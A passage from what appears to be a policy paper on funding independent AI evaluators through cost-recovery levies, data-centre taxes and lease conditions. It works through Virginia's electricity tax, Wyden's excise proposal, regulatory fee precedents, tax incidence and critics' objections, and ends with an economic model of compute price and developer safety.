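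Congress could make the condition more durable by writing it into the law that authorises the leases. A later Congress could repeal the law, but a new president couldn't do so alone. The lease could also give evaluators or the fund's administrator their own right to enforce the condition, so that officials couldn't quietly let it lapse. Rent is easier to protect, because a company can pay several years in advance into a fund that evaluators draw on.

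A government has the most bargaining power before it signs a lease. According to Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, DOE turned down the Tennessee proposals to concentrate on completing and signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. Officials could still ask for evaluation in any lease they haven't yet signed, including later phases at Portsmouth. Once they sign, the next good opportunity may not come until the lease is up for renewal, ten or more years later.

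## Levies: compulsory assessments on developers and data centres

A company that builds on private land and generates its own electricity can avoid the conditions in a public lease, but it can't refuse to pay a levy.

A legislature can set the amount of a levy in two ways. With a fixed-rate tax, it chooses a rate, such as 5 cents per accelerator-hour, and the fund receives whatever the tax raises. With cost recovery, officials approve a budget and then divide it among the payers. Most of the American levies on AI and data centres proposed in 2026 are fixed-rate taxes, while regulators funded by their industries mostly use some form of cost recovery.

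### How cost recovery divides a budget

The formula is:

payer's share = budget × payer's base / total base

Suppose evaluators need the $500 million reference budget, and three developers use 10 billion accelerator-hours a year between them, adjusted for chip speed. Company A uses 5 billion, B uses 3 billion and C uses 2 billion. A's share is:

$500 million × 5 billion / 10 billion = $250 million

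B owes $150 million and C owes $100 million. Each company pays 5 cents an hour, so a fixed-rate tax of 5 cents would have produced the same bills this year, but the results differ once the hours change.

| What happens | A owes | B owes | C owes | Fund receives under cost recovery | Fund receives at a fixed 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $250m | $150m | $100m | $500m | $500m |
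| All three double their hours | $250m | $150m | $100m | $500m | $1,000m |
| All three halve their hours | $250m | $150m | $100m | $500m | $250m |
| C moves its computing abroad | $312.5m | $187.5m | None | $500m | $400m |
| A hides 1 billion hours | $222m | $167m | $111m | $500m | $450m |

Cost recovery suits evaluation because evaluators' funding doesn't fall when the AI industry slumps. It doesn't rise automatically in a boom either, so somebody has to approve a bigger budget when there is more to test.

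Cost recovery also shifts the loss from the fund to the other companies when one company underreports its hours. At a fixed 5 cents an hour, A saves $50 million by hiding a billion hours, and the fund loses that amount. Under cost recovery, A saves only about $28 million, which B and C have to pay, so they would have good reason to support audits of A's logs.

The main weakness of a levy is that so few frontier AI companies would pay it. If a company that paid half the levy moved abroad, the other companies' bills would double, which would give them a reason to leave too. A law could limit how much any company's bill rises in one year and cover the shortfall from a reserve.

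### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia has combined the two methods. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 through June 2028. The state's general fund keeps up to $600 million a year. The State Corporation Commission, which collects the tax, deducts its costs from any excess and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid.

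National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* gives the example of a year in which the tax raises $650 million, which is $50 million above the cap. The state refunds the excess, so an operator that paid $6.5 million, or 1 percent of the total, gets $500,000 back. Its net bill is $6 million, which is 1 percent of $600 million. Above the cap, the tax therefore follows the cost-recovery formula with a budget of $600 million.

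The Virginia General Assembly estimates that the tax will raise the full $600 million each year. Raising that much requires taxing about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or a constant draw of 6.2 gigawatts. Virginia alone expects to collect more than the entire reference budget for evaluation. Based on Valenti's figures for Stargate Abilene, a campus the size of Abilene would owe Virginia roughly $100 million a year, or about 3 cents per GPU-hour.

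Collection is fairly simple because power suppliers already bill data centres by the kilowatt-hour, and they list the tax as a separate item. Operators that generate their own power report their use to the state's environmental agency, which checks it with the Commission. The law excludes facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications, but it doesn't distinguish AI from other computing.

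The law puts the money in the general fund without earmarking it. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, links the revenue to lower premiums for 200,000 Virginians, but warns that the state could gain a financial interest in more data centres being built. Evaluators who depended on a fixed-rate tax could likewise gain an interest in the growth of AI. Under cost recovery, extra data centres would not increase their budget.

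The purpose of the charge changed during the negotiations. The chair of the state Senate's finance committee first presented it as an impact fee to help mitigate the industry's environmental effects, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*. She still preferred to end the industry's sales-tax exemption. The final deal kept the exemption through 2035. The exemption costs the state roughly three times what the new tax can raise, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026).

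TaxProf Blog also calls the deal essentially what industry lobbyists asked for. A levy for evaluators could lose its purpose in a similar bargain, so its supporters would need to insist on the earmark as firmly as on the rate. They would also need a longer term, because evaluators can't build permanent teams on a tax that expires after two years.

### Local taxes on equipment

Virginia's counties also tax the computers inside data centres. In 2025 Henrico County raised its rate on data-centre equipment from $0.40 to $2.60 per $100 of assessed value, according to the AI Now Institute's *Institute Aggressive Taxation on Hyperscaler Data Centers*. The owner of servers assessed at $100 million would owe $2.6 million a year instead of $400,000. Prince William County raised its rate from $2.15 to $3.70, but that rate applies to all businesses' computers, not only those in data centres.

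County property taxes usually pay for schools, police and other local services. A county has little reason to spend this money on testing models whose risks fall on the whole country. If several counties did so, each would have to find its own evaluators or agree with the others to set up a common fund.

Local taxes are more useful as examples of how to define what gets taxed. A Wyoming committee voted 13 to 1 in November 2026 for a bill that would tax data centres at the same rate as factories, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Legislators Advance Bill To Tax Big Data Centers Like Factories* (2026). Senator Cale Case proposed a minimum size of one acre, because the draft could otherwise have covered an office server room. Representative J.R. Riggins asked whether the minimum applied to each building or the whole site, since a company could fill five acres with buildings that were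 each under an acre.

Case doubted that companies would bother, because the assessment ratios differed by only 2 percentage points. He may be right about Wyoming. But a charge that costs a developer $50 million a year would give it a much stronger reason to redesign a campus, so a law should apply any threshold to the combined total for all sites under common control.

### Wyden's excise tax and other federal proposals

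Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, has made the most detailed federal proposal. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a white paper from August 2026, describes an excise tax that operators would pay on the gross receipts of data centres in the United States, at a "low single-digit rate". The tax would exclude internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments, and small local operators that don't sell to hyperscalers (the largest cloud and technology companies).

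All but the largest operators would get tax relief for equipment that predates the recent boom. A data centre with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20 percent less tax.

The white paper also covers developers that use their own chips and so have no rental receipts. Officials would calculate a minimum taxable amount for such a company by adding together part of the cost of its buildings and equipment, its annual expenses such as wages and electricity, and a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The company would pay tax on this minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever was greater.

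Owner Inc., the developer in the earlier example, runs a billion accelerator-hours on its own machines. If officials count $900 million for its buildings and equipment and $300 million for other expenses, then add a 25 percent margin, its deemed receipts are $1.5 billion. At an illustrative rate of 2 percent, it owes $30 million. Renter Inc.'s cloud supplier, with $2 billion in actual receipts, owes $40 million. Owner still pays less, but the gap is much smaller than under a simple revenue tax. Disputes would then be about the margin and how quickly chips lose their value.

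The minimum would apply to operators above a certain size, for example those with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets. It would also apply to any site where more than half is used by one customer, if that customer spends at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services. The second test could cover a frontier developer that owns no data centres. The staff left open how to treat data centres abroad that serve Americans, though they would tax services sold to Americans from data centres in space.

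Senator Wyden published draft legislation on 23 October. It leaves the tax rate "to be determined", but the rate would be higher for data centres that hyperscalers use, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* objects that even a low rate on receipts could take most of the profit from some data centres.

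In August the staff had asked for comments on how to spend the money and noted that Wyden wanted to prioritize people harmed by AI's economic effects. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) says the excise tax would fund assistance for workers. Evaluators would need only a small part of the receipts. If they received 2 percent, receipts of $25 billion would be enough to cover the reference budget.

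Other members of Congress would tax different things and fund different purposes. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026) divides the revenue among named federal trust funds, and the money could pay for public lands, affordable housing, infrastructure and hazardous waste clean-up.

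Salinas's estimate implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of consumption, which matches Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate for American data centres in 2023. Actual revenue could be higher if consumption has grown since then. Congress could earmark a data-centre tax for evaluation by adding one more fund to a list like the bill's, and 28 percent of the revenue Salinas estimates would cover the whole reference budget.

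Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax tokens at a rate tied to unemployment and put the money in a trust fund for jobs programmes. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a 10 percent tax on data centres' gross revenue, far above Wyden's range. Senator Bernie Moreno would tax data centres an amount equal to any state or local incentives they receive. Moreno's tax would raise less money as it achieved its aim, because states would stop offering incentives that the federal government took back.

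Wyden will chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, which improves his draft's prospects. In *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), Akin nevertheless considers removing existing tax breaks an easier target than the new excise tax, because some Republicans already support removing them. Akin cites an estimate that stopping AI data centres from deducting the full cost of equipment immediately would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. But that money would be ordinary tax revenue, with none earmarked for evaluators. Mayer Brown notes that Congress also needs more than $100 billion for its next highway programme.

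### New York's assessment on frontier developers

New York has probably come closest to billing frontier developers for their own oversight. As amended in 2026, its RAISE Act creates an AI office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The act appears to let the department recover the office's operating costs by charging large frontier developers, and to give it some freedom in deciding how much each one pays. The act's main duties take effect in January 2027.

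A company counts as a large frontier developer if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP and has annual revenue above $500 million. Training compute therefore helps determine which companies pay, but not how much they pay.

The department already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them, generally in proportion to their size, such as their assets or premiums. It could similarly divide a $10 million office budget among developers in proportion to their revenue, so a company with 40 percent of the group's revenue would owe $4 million. It could use accelerator-hours instead of revenue, but developers would have to report them.

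The assessment would pay for state officials who receive safety plans and incident reports. It would not create an earmarked fund for independent evaluators, though the same legal mechanism could collect money for one. A federal bill from Senator Richard Durbin would use cost recovery on a smaller scale. According to PolicyRisk's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), states could charge fees to help pay for collecting energy and water reports from sites with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts.

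### What older regulators charge

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the board's annual budget, which was about $400 million in 2025. Most of the money comes from an accounting support fee. Public companies pay the fee in proportion to their market value, though the smallest pay nothing, and brokers and dealers pay a separate share.

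The accounting firms that the board inspects pay only minor fees, so it doesn't rely on them for most of its income. An AI fund could copy this by charging cloud companies or large business users of AI. But many frontier developers' suppliers are also their investors or parent companies, so the fund would often be less independent of the developers than it appeared.

The PCAOB's enforcement method would transfer more easily. An accounting firm may not sign a clean audit opinion for a company whose support fee is overdue, unless the company has formally disputed the bill. Public companies need that opinion, so few will risk losing it over a modest fee. An AI law could bar evaluators from issuing a final certificate to a developer that hadn't paid the fund.

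The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover nearly all of its budget from the industry, apart from activities that Congress excludes. It charges applicants and licence holders for work on their cases, at a little over $300 an hour in 2025. It recovers most of the rest through annual fees, which are the same for every operating power reactor.

Hourly billing makes the company that causes extra work pay for it. An AI developer billed this way would have a reason to describe a significant update as a minor one, because a retest after an update costs a little over $2 million in the high case of the worked budget. Spreading the cost of retests across all developers through an annual share removes that incentive.

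Reactor closures have also left the NRC with fewer payers to cover its fixed costs. In 2018 Congress capped the annual fee per reactor at its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. The cap protects the remaining owners, but if enough reactors close, the NRC must cut its costs or find other money.

The Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies fees under a law first passed in 1992. Congress sets a target for total fee revenue, adjusted for inflation and workload, and the agency sets individual fees to meet it. In fiscal 2026, a new drug application with clinical data cost about $4.7 million, and companies paid about $440,000 a year for each approved product. The annual fees are supposed to bring in 80 percent of the target and the application fees 20 percent.

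This division protects the agency's income in years when few companies apply. An AI fund needs similar protection, because standing costs make up over a third of spending in the high case, before the reserve.

The FDA may use the fees only if Congress also provides a minimum amount of public funding. Without this rule, Congress could cut that funding by a dollar for every dollar companies paid. A levy for AI evaluation would need the same protection, or Congress could use it to replace CAISI's budget. The drug fees also expire every five years unless Congress renews them. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry, which gives companies a chance to influence how the agency works.

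### The European Union's fee on large platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the European Commission to charge very large platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them. A service counts as very large if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission estimates its costs for the following year, divides them among providers mainly according to user numbers, and limits each provider's fee to 0.05 percent of its worldwide annual net income. It charges any amount above that limit to the other providers.

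Suppose supervision costs €45 million, roughly what the Commission charged in the first round, and a platform has 10 percent of the users. Its initial share is €4.5 million. If its worldwide net income is €2 billion, it pays €1 million, and other platforms cover the remaining €3.5 million. A platform that made a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta complained that this left profitable companies with a disproportionate share of the cost.

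The same cap would work badly for frontier AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable (Ramzanali 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*). All three could train frontier models and owe nothing, while Google paid for most of the testing. A cap based on revenue or on spending on compute would avoid this problem.

Meta and TikTok challenged the Commission's decisions on their first fees. On 10 September 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, annulled those decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the decisions themselves. The Digital Services Act required it to do so in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court treated the method as an essential part of the fee because the user count determines each platform's share.

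The court kept the fees in effect for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected the procedure, so Meta and TikTok didn't get an immediate refund. A Commission spokesperson said that the correction was purely formal and that the Commission would adopt a delegated act and then new fee decisions.

A compute charge could fail in the same way. The formula for dividing a budget by accelerator-hours is simple, but the rules for weighting different chips and counting idle hours would decide who paid tens of millions of dollars. If A's chips counted for 20 percent more than officials first assumed, its 5 billion weighted hours would become 6 billion, and its share of the $500 million would rise from $250 million to about $273 million. The body with legal authority to make the rules should publicly adopt the weights before anyone is billed.

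### Why it matters whether a levy is a fee or a tax

In American law, a fee usually pays for serving or regulating the payer, while a tax raises money for the public and needn't give the payer anything in return. Courts look at how a charge works, not just its name, so Virginia couldn't have settled the legal status of its electricity tax by continuing to call it an impact fee.

The difference between a fee and a tax affects what an agency can do by itself. A 1952 statute lets federal agencies charge for services that benefit a particular recipient. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court read that power narrowly to keep agencies from levying taxes under the name of fees. CAISI might be able to charge a developer that requests a test, but it would need a new act of Congress to bill the whole industry for testing that protects the public.

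Congress can give an agency the power to impose a levy and let it work out the amount. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Company* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld charges on pipeline companies that paid for federal safety programmes. The law let the Transportation Department base the charges on pipeline length, volume of gas or oil, or revenue, and limited the total to 105 percent of what Congress had appropriated for the programmes. The Court said the charges would be valid even if they were taxes. A compute levy for safety would be very similar, with charges based on accelerator-hours instead of pipeline miles.

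The most recent test was *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), about the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The fund recovers its costs from telecom companies in proportion to their revenue. Each quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) estimates those costs and divides them by the companies' expected revenue from interstate and international services. Each company then pays that percentage of its own revenue.

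Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, argued that Congress had unlawfully given away its power to tax because the statute set no rate and no maximum. The Court rejected this argument six to three. It reasoned that the statute requires the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for the programme, which rules out collecting much more or much less, and that Congress had described whom the programme should serve and what it should provide. The Court applied its usual test for delegations rather than a stricter one for taxes.

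Congress could therefore probably order AI developers to pay whatever is sufficient for a defined programme, such as two evaluations a year of every model above a threshold, and let an agency set the annual sum. An order to collect whatever the agency thinks useful for AI safety would be easier to challenge in court. A dollar limit would add some protection, because the three dissenting justices objected strongly to the lack of one.

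A private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, also administers the Universal Service Fund, preparing the cost estimates and collecting the money. The Court accepted this because the FCC makes the final decisions. The pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose could use the same arrangement, with an independent administrator drawing up the evaluation budget and a public agency approving the assessment.

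The fund also shows why the choice of base matters. As customers moved from long-distance calls to services that the charge doesn't cover, its rate rose from about 6 percent in 2000 to about 36 percent in 2025. The rate of a levy on training compute alone could rise in the same way if developers moved more of their work to inference.

Calling the charge a tax can make it easier to pass in Congress. Faivre and Cen note that budget reconciliation lets the Senate approve major tax legislation by a simple majority, without the 60 votes normally needed to end a filibuster. But the Senate's rules exclude provisions from reconciliation if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other policy. In 2025 the Senate's parliamentarian objected on those grounds to a plan to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. A compute tax might therefore pass without the duty to let evaluators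 test models, so evaluators would have funding but no guaranteed access.

The label can have the opposite effect in a state. California requires two-thirds of each house to approve a tax increase, and its constitution counts most compulsory charges as taxes. It exempts charges that cover the reasonable cost of issuing licences and carrying out inspections and audits. A charge that paid only for required audits of AI developers might therefore pass by a simple majority, but one that also paid for general safety research might need a two-thirds vote. Local governments often have less freedom still. Ramzanali notes that some need the state's permission to impose new taxes.

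In the EU, tax measures generally need the agreement of every member state, and the legal basis for the Digital Services Act doesn't cover taxes. A fee limited to the cost of supervision could be part of an ordinary law, which needs only a qualified majority of governments and the European Parliament's approval. A single government could veto an AI levy that raised more than the cost of evaluation.

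## Setting the rate and finding out who bears it

After choosing a base and a legal form for the charge, a legislature has to set the rate, which is the budget divided by the base. For the $500 million reference budget, the rate ranges from less than 0.1 percent to about 13 percent, depending on which base the law uses. Whether critics of compute taxes are right depends largely on where a scheme falls in that range.

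### The rate each base would need

Suppose Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft make capital investments of $725 billion in 2026, and the law charges them a share of it. The rate is:

$500 million / $725 billion = 0.069 percent

That is 69 cents on every $1,000, and more exact figures hardly change it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the companies' latest combined guidance at $720 billion to $740 billion. The high case of the worked budget, $495.1 million, is 0.068 percent of the $730 billion midpoint, or 68 cents on every $1,000. At $730 billion a year, the four companies spend about $500 million every six hours.

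Capital spending is a convenient measure but a poor base for the charge. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and developers that rent their computing power would owe nothing directly. Charging developers instead would require a higher rate to raise the same amount, because the base is smaller.

| Base | Size | Rate to raise $500m | Rate to raise $24m (low case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of four companies | $730bn in 2026 | 0.068 percent | 0.003 percent |
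| Nvidia's data-centre sales worldwide | $430bn a year | 0.12 percent | 0.006 percent |
| Amazon's cloud revenue | $184bn a year | 0.27 percent | 0.013 percent |
| Electricity used by US data centres | 176bn kilowatt-hours in 2023 | 0.28 cents per kilowatt-hour | 0.014 cents |
| Frontier developers' accelerator-hours, large base | 50bn hours (assumed) | 1 cent an hour | 0.05 cents |
| Frontier developers' accelerator-hours, small base | 10bn hours (assumed) | 5 cents an hour | 0.24 cents |
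| Token sales | $50bn (assumed) | 1 percent | 0.05 percent |
| Ten training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP | $3.8bn | 13 percent | 0.6 percent |

The chip figure is four times the $107.6 billion that Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October 2026. The cloud figure is four times the $46 billion that Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* gives for Amazon's third-quarter cloud revenue, and it includes a lot of ordinary computing. The rate on training runs is higher than the 7 percent calculated earlier because computation has become cheaper since 2024, so the same runs are worth less.

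To express an hourly fee as a percentage, officials need a rental price. In mid-October, the price of an hour on an H100 was $2.74 in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A fee of 5 cents is 1.8 percent of the transaction price, and a fee of 1 cent is 0.36 percent.

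Accelerator-hours used by frontier developers are the best base for this purpose, so a rate of 0.36 to 1.8 percent is a fairer test of the objections than 0.07 percent. Three campuses the size of Stargate Abilene would provide more than 10 billion hours a year, which suggests the true rate is nearer 0.36 percent, but nobody has published the total hours that frontier developers use.

### Who ends up paying

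The company that pays the charge to the government may recover the money by raising prices or by paying its suppliers less. Economists call the final division of the burden the incidence of the charge.

Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 accelerators and can't get any more this year. It rents them all at $2.74 an hour, and at a higher price some would sit idle. The government then starts charging the company 5 cents for every hour rented. Customers value the chips as much as they did before, so $2.74 is still the highest price at which the company can rent out all 1,000. Customers pay the same price and the company keeps $2.69, so the charge comes entirely out of the scarcity rent.

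When supply can change, some of the charge moves to buyers:

buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which suppliers increase the quantity they offer when the price rises by 1 percent. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their use in response to the same rise, written as a positive number. The formula holds because the charge must reduce purchases and supply by the same amount. If sellers respond to price more strongly than buyers do, buyers bear most of the charge through a higher price.

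Nobody has reliable estimates of these elasticities for AI compute, so the values here are illustrative. If supply elasticity is 0.1 over one year and demand elasticity is 0.5, buyers bear 0.1/0.6, or 17 percent, of the charge, which is less than a cent of a 5-cent charge. Over five years, manufacturers can build factories and cloud companies can cancel or expand data centres. If supply elasticity rises to 2 and demand elasticity stays at 0.5, buyers bear 2/2.5, or 80 percent, and pay 4 cents.

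Recent prices suggest that supply is close to fixed over a year. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on 7 September, 22 percent more than a month earlier. An H200 cost $4.56 and a B200 $6.75. The H100 dates from 2022, and its price would normally fall as newer chips arrive, but companies that couldn't get enough of the newer ones seem to have bid it up. Microsoft has also cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, Fitzgerald reports, so money alone couldn't speed up supply.

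The clearest gap between price and cost is in China, where export controls block supply. A rack of B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Some of the extra $2.2 million covers smugglers' costs and risks, so it isn't all rent.

Supply can grow over five years. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and it expects to take up $203 billion of that in its next fiscal year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* attributes the latest increase mainly to long-term contracts for memory. Manufacturers who sign such contracts can afford to expand. The assumption of fixed supply therefore fits the first year or so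 of a compute charge, and buyers would probably bear most of the charge after five years.

Much of today's rent may also go to Nvidia rather than to the data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent, so only about $25 of every $100 in sales went on direct costs. The rest has to cover research as well as profit, but it gives Nvidia far more room to absorb a charge than a cloud company with large debts has. A charge on operators could eventually reach Nvidia if it made them bid less for chips. How much would reach Nvidia is uncertain, because the formula assumes competing sellers and Nvidia has a lot of power over its prices.

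Charging only frontier developers complicates the argument from scarcity, because a cloud company can rent the same chips to a bank instead of accepting a lower price from OpenAI. Suppose the total supply is fixed, frontier developers use half of it, and every customer has a demand elasticity of 0.5. A 5-cent charge then raises the developers' price by 2.5 cents and lowers everyone else's by 2.5 cents. If frontier developers use only a fifth of the chips, they pay 4 cents more. A threshold that exempts hospitals and universities therefore shifts some of the burden from chip owners to developers, even in a shortage. A legislature may want this, since developers create the need for evaluation, but it weakens the claim that a charge on scarce compute doesn't change how the compute is used.

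### The case against taxing compute

In Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht also relies on Diamond and Mirrlees's result about not distorting production. A compute tax raises the cost of drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, which all use compute. Data centres are also capital, and Albrecht argues that workers end up bearing a capital tax through lower wages where investors can easily put their money elsewhere. He considers whether governments should subsidise compute instead, because chip makers learn from experience and other companies benefit, but he doubts that anyone knows how to subsidise it well.

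These are standard results in public finance, and Albrecht applies them to taxes meant to slow automation or pay for large welfare programmes. The effects are small at the rates considered here. If compute made up half of a developer's costs and the developer passed on a 1.8 percent charge in full, its customers would pay about 0.9 percent more. For a drug company that spent 5 percent of its budget on AI, total costs would rise by less than 0.05 percent.

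Using the five-year elasticities, a 1.8 percent charge reduces accelerator-hours by about 0.7 percent. On 10 billion hours worth $27.4 billion, the lost transactions would have been worth roughly $1.8 million more to buyers and sellers than they cost. This efficiency loss is small compared with the $500 million raised, but the estimate assumes that compute bears no other taxes. If existing taxes already made up 10 percent of the price, each lost transaction would also cost the government the other taxes on it. The extra loss would then be about $22 million even at this low rate, or about 4 percent of the money raised.

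Compute also has tax advantages. Albrecht cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's point that a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax, including payroll tax, than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. Ramzanali argues that preferential tax policies help fund the AI boom. If they are right, a small charge on compute would offset part of an existing distortion. Albrecht would rather remove the distortion directly, which would be more efficient but wouldn't fund evaluators.

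In *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* (2026), Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, objects to taxing revenue when profits are thin. Michel adds a 3 percent revenue tax to the existing taxes on a model data centre with revenue of $220 million and a profit margin of 15 percent. The tax costs $6.6 million, a fifth of the $33 million profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes already take 80 percent of the profit, nothing is left. At the rates an evaluation fund would need, the tax would take a much smaller share of the profit.

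| Rate on revenue | Tax on the model data centre | Share of profit at a 15 percent margin | Share of profit at a 10 percent margin | All taxes in Santa Clara County, at a 15 percent margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | $6.6m | 20 percent | 30 percent | 100 percent |
| 1.8 percent | $4.0m | 12 percent | 18 percent | 92 percent |
| 0.36 percent | $0.8m | 2.4 percent | 3.6 percent | 82 percent |
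| 0.1 percent | $0.22m | 0.7 percent | 1 percent | 81 percent |

The objection has almost no force at a tenth of a percent, but it is still serious at 1.8 percent, and a designer who found that the base was only 10 billion hours could not dismiss it.

Michel's calculation holds the data centre's revenue constant, so the operator bears the whole tax. Albrecht, writing about drug companies and weather forecasters, assumes that their suppliers pass the tax on to them. Both can be right about different periods, but a critic can't count the same dollar of tax as both a loss to the operator and a cost to the customer.

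The Tax Foundation, another critic, makes the same point about revenue taxes. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson show that a 4 percent tax on receipts would take 40 percent of net income from a company with a 10 percent profit margin, and 200 percent from one with a 2 percent margin. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the same companies would pay 1 percent and 5 percent of their net income.

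Their only revenue estimate is for ending immediate deductions for data-centre equipment, as Senator Mark Warner's bill would. This would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or $18.2 billion after allowing for a smaller economy, which would shrink by less than 0.05 percent in the long run. The uncertainty is large, with conventional estimates ranging from $17.5 billion to about $46.5 billion. The bill would be a bad source of income for evaluators because it mostly brings forward tax that companies would have paid later, raising $6.9 billion in 2027 but losing $1.1 billion in 2036.

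ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from a Washington think tank that promotes technological innovation, warns that a tax would drive investment abroad. ITIF names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places where companies are already looking for sites, but doesn't estimate how much computing would move. (Its other arguments, about unemployment and the shrinking share of income that goes to workers, concern taxes meant to replace wage taxes.)

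Developers can move their work when they have a strong enough reason. Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips at home rent them overseas, and Tencent has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia. But those companies face a ban, and a fee of a few cents gives developers much less reason to move. At Abilene, a fee of 1 cent an hour would cost $35 million a year, about a third of what Virginia's electricity tax would cost a campus of that size. A fee of 5 cents would cost $175 million, or nearly 2 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which could easily affect where a company builds its next campus. The objection therefore still holds at the higher rate unless the law also covers hours that developers use abroad.

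A lower rate doesn't make the tax base easier to define. Albrecht asks whether a GPU rendering a video game counts as taxable compute, and what stops companies from relabelling their work. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* raises the same problem with tokens. Charging only developers above a training threshold would exempt gamers and laptops, but officials would still have to decide how to weight different chips and check the logs. If that cost $10 million a year, it would take 2 percent of a $500 million fund and about 40 percent of a $24 million one. A new charge might not be worth collecting for the low-case budget.

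Critics can also ask why evaluators shouldn't be paid out of ordinary taxes. Lautz and colleagues point out that corporate income tax will already collect part of any large profits from AI. On efficiency alone, ordinary taxes are probably the better choice, since $500 million is small beside the federal budget. The case for a separate charge depends on whether it would give evaluators a more reliable income than yearly funding from Congress.

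### What the price of compute does to safety

Some people would welcome a higher price for compute because it would slow AI development. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines whether a higher price would also make development safer. In the paper's model, several developers race to build a powerful system. Each buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

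If a developer spends Xp of its compute on performance and Xs on safety, it achieves:

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α / p^θ

Here p is performance and s measures safety as odds, so s = 9 means a 90% chance that the developer causes no disaster. A and B are the developer's productivity in each kind of work, and α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. θ determines how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier, as it might for a self-driving car that nobody would buy unless it was safe.

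A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total performance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, and σ is the probability that none does. Each developer chooses Xp and Xs to maximise:

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

The prize for winning safely is 1, and each developer loses d in a disaster. With two equal developers that each have safety odds of 9, σ is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If d is 1, each expects to gain 0.405 from the prize and lose 0.19 from the risk of disaster, which leaves 0.215 before it pays for compute. If one developer spent more on performance, it would be more likely to win and its rival less likely, but both would bear the added danger. Competition therefore pushes both developers to take more risk than they would choose together.

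Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher compute price increases safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. (The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but its formal result and equations agree on the version given here.) For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1, and a price rise makes each developer cut both kinds of compute by 10 percent. If θ is 1.5, the odds of safety rise by about 2.7 percent, because weaker systems are much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by about 2.6 percent, because the loss of safety work matters more.

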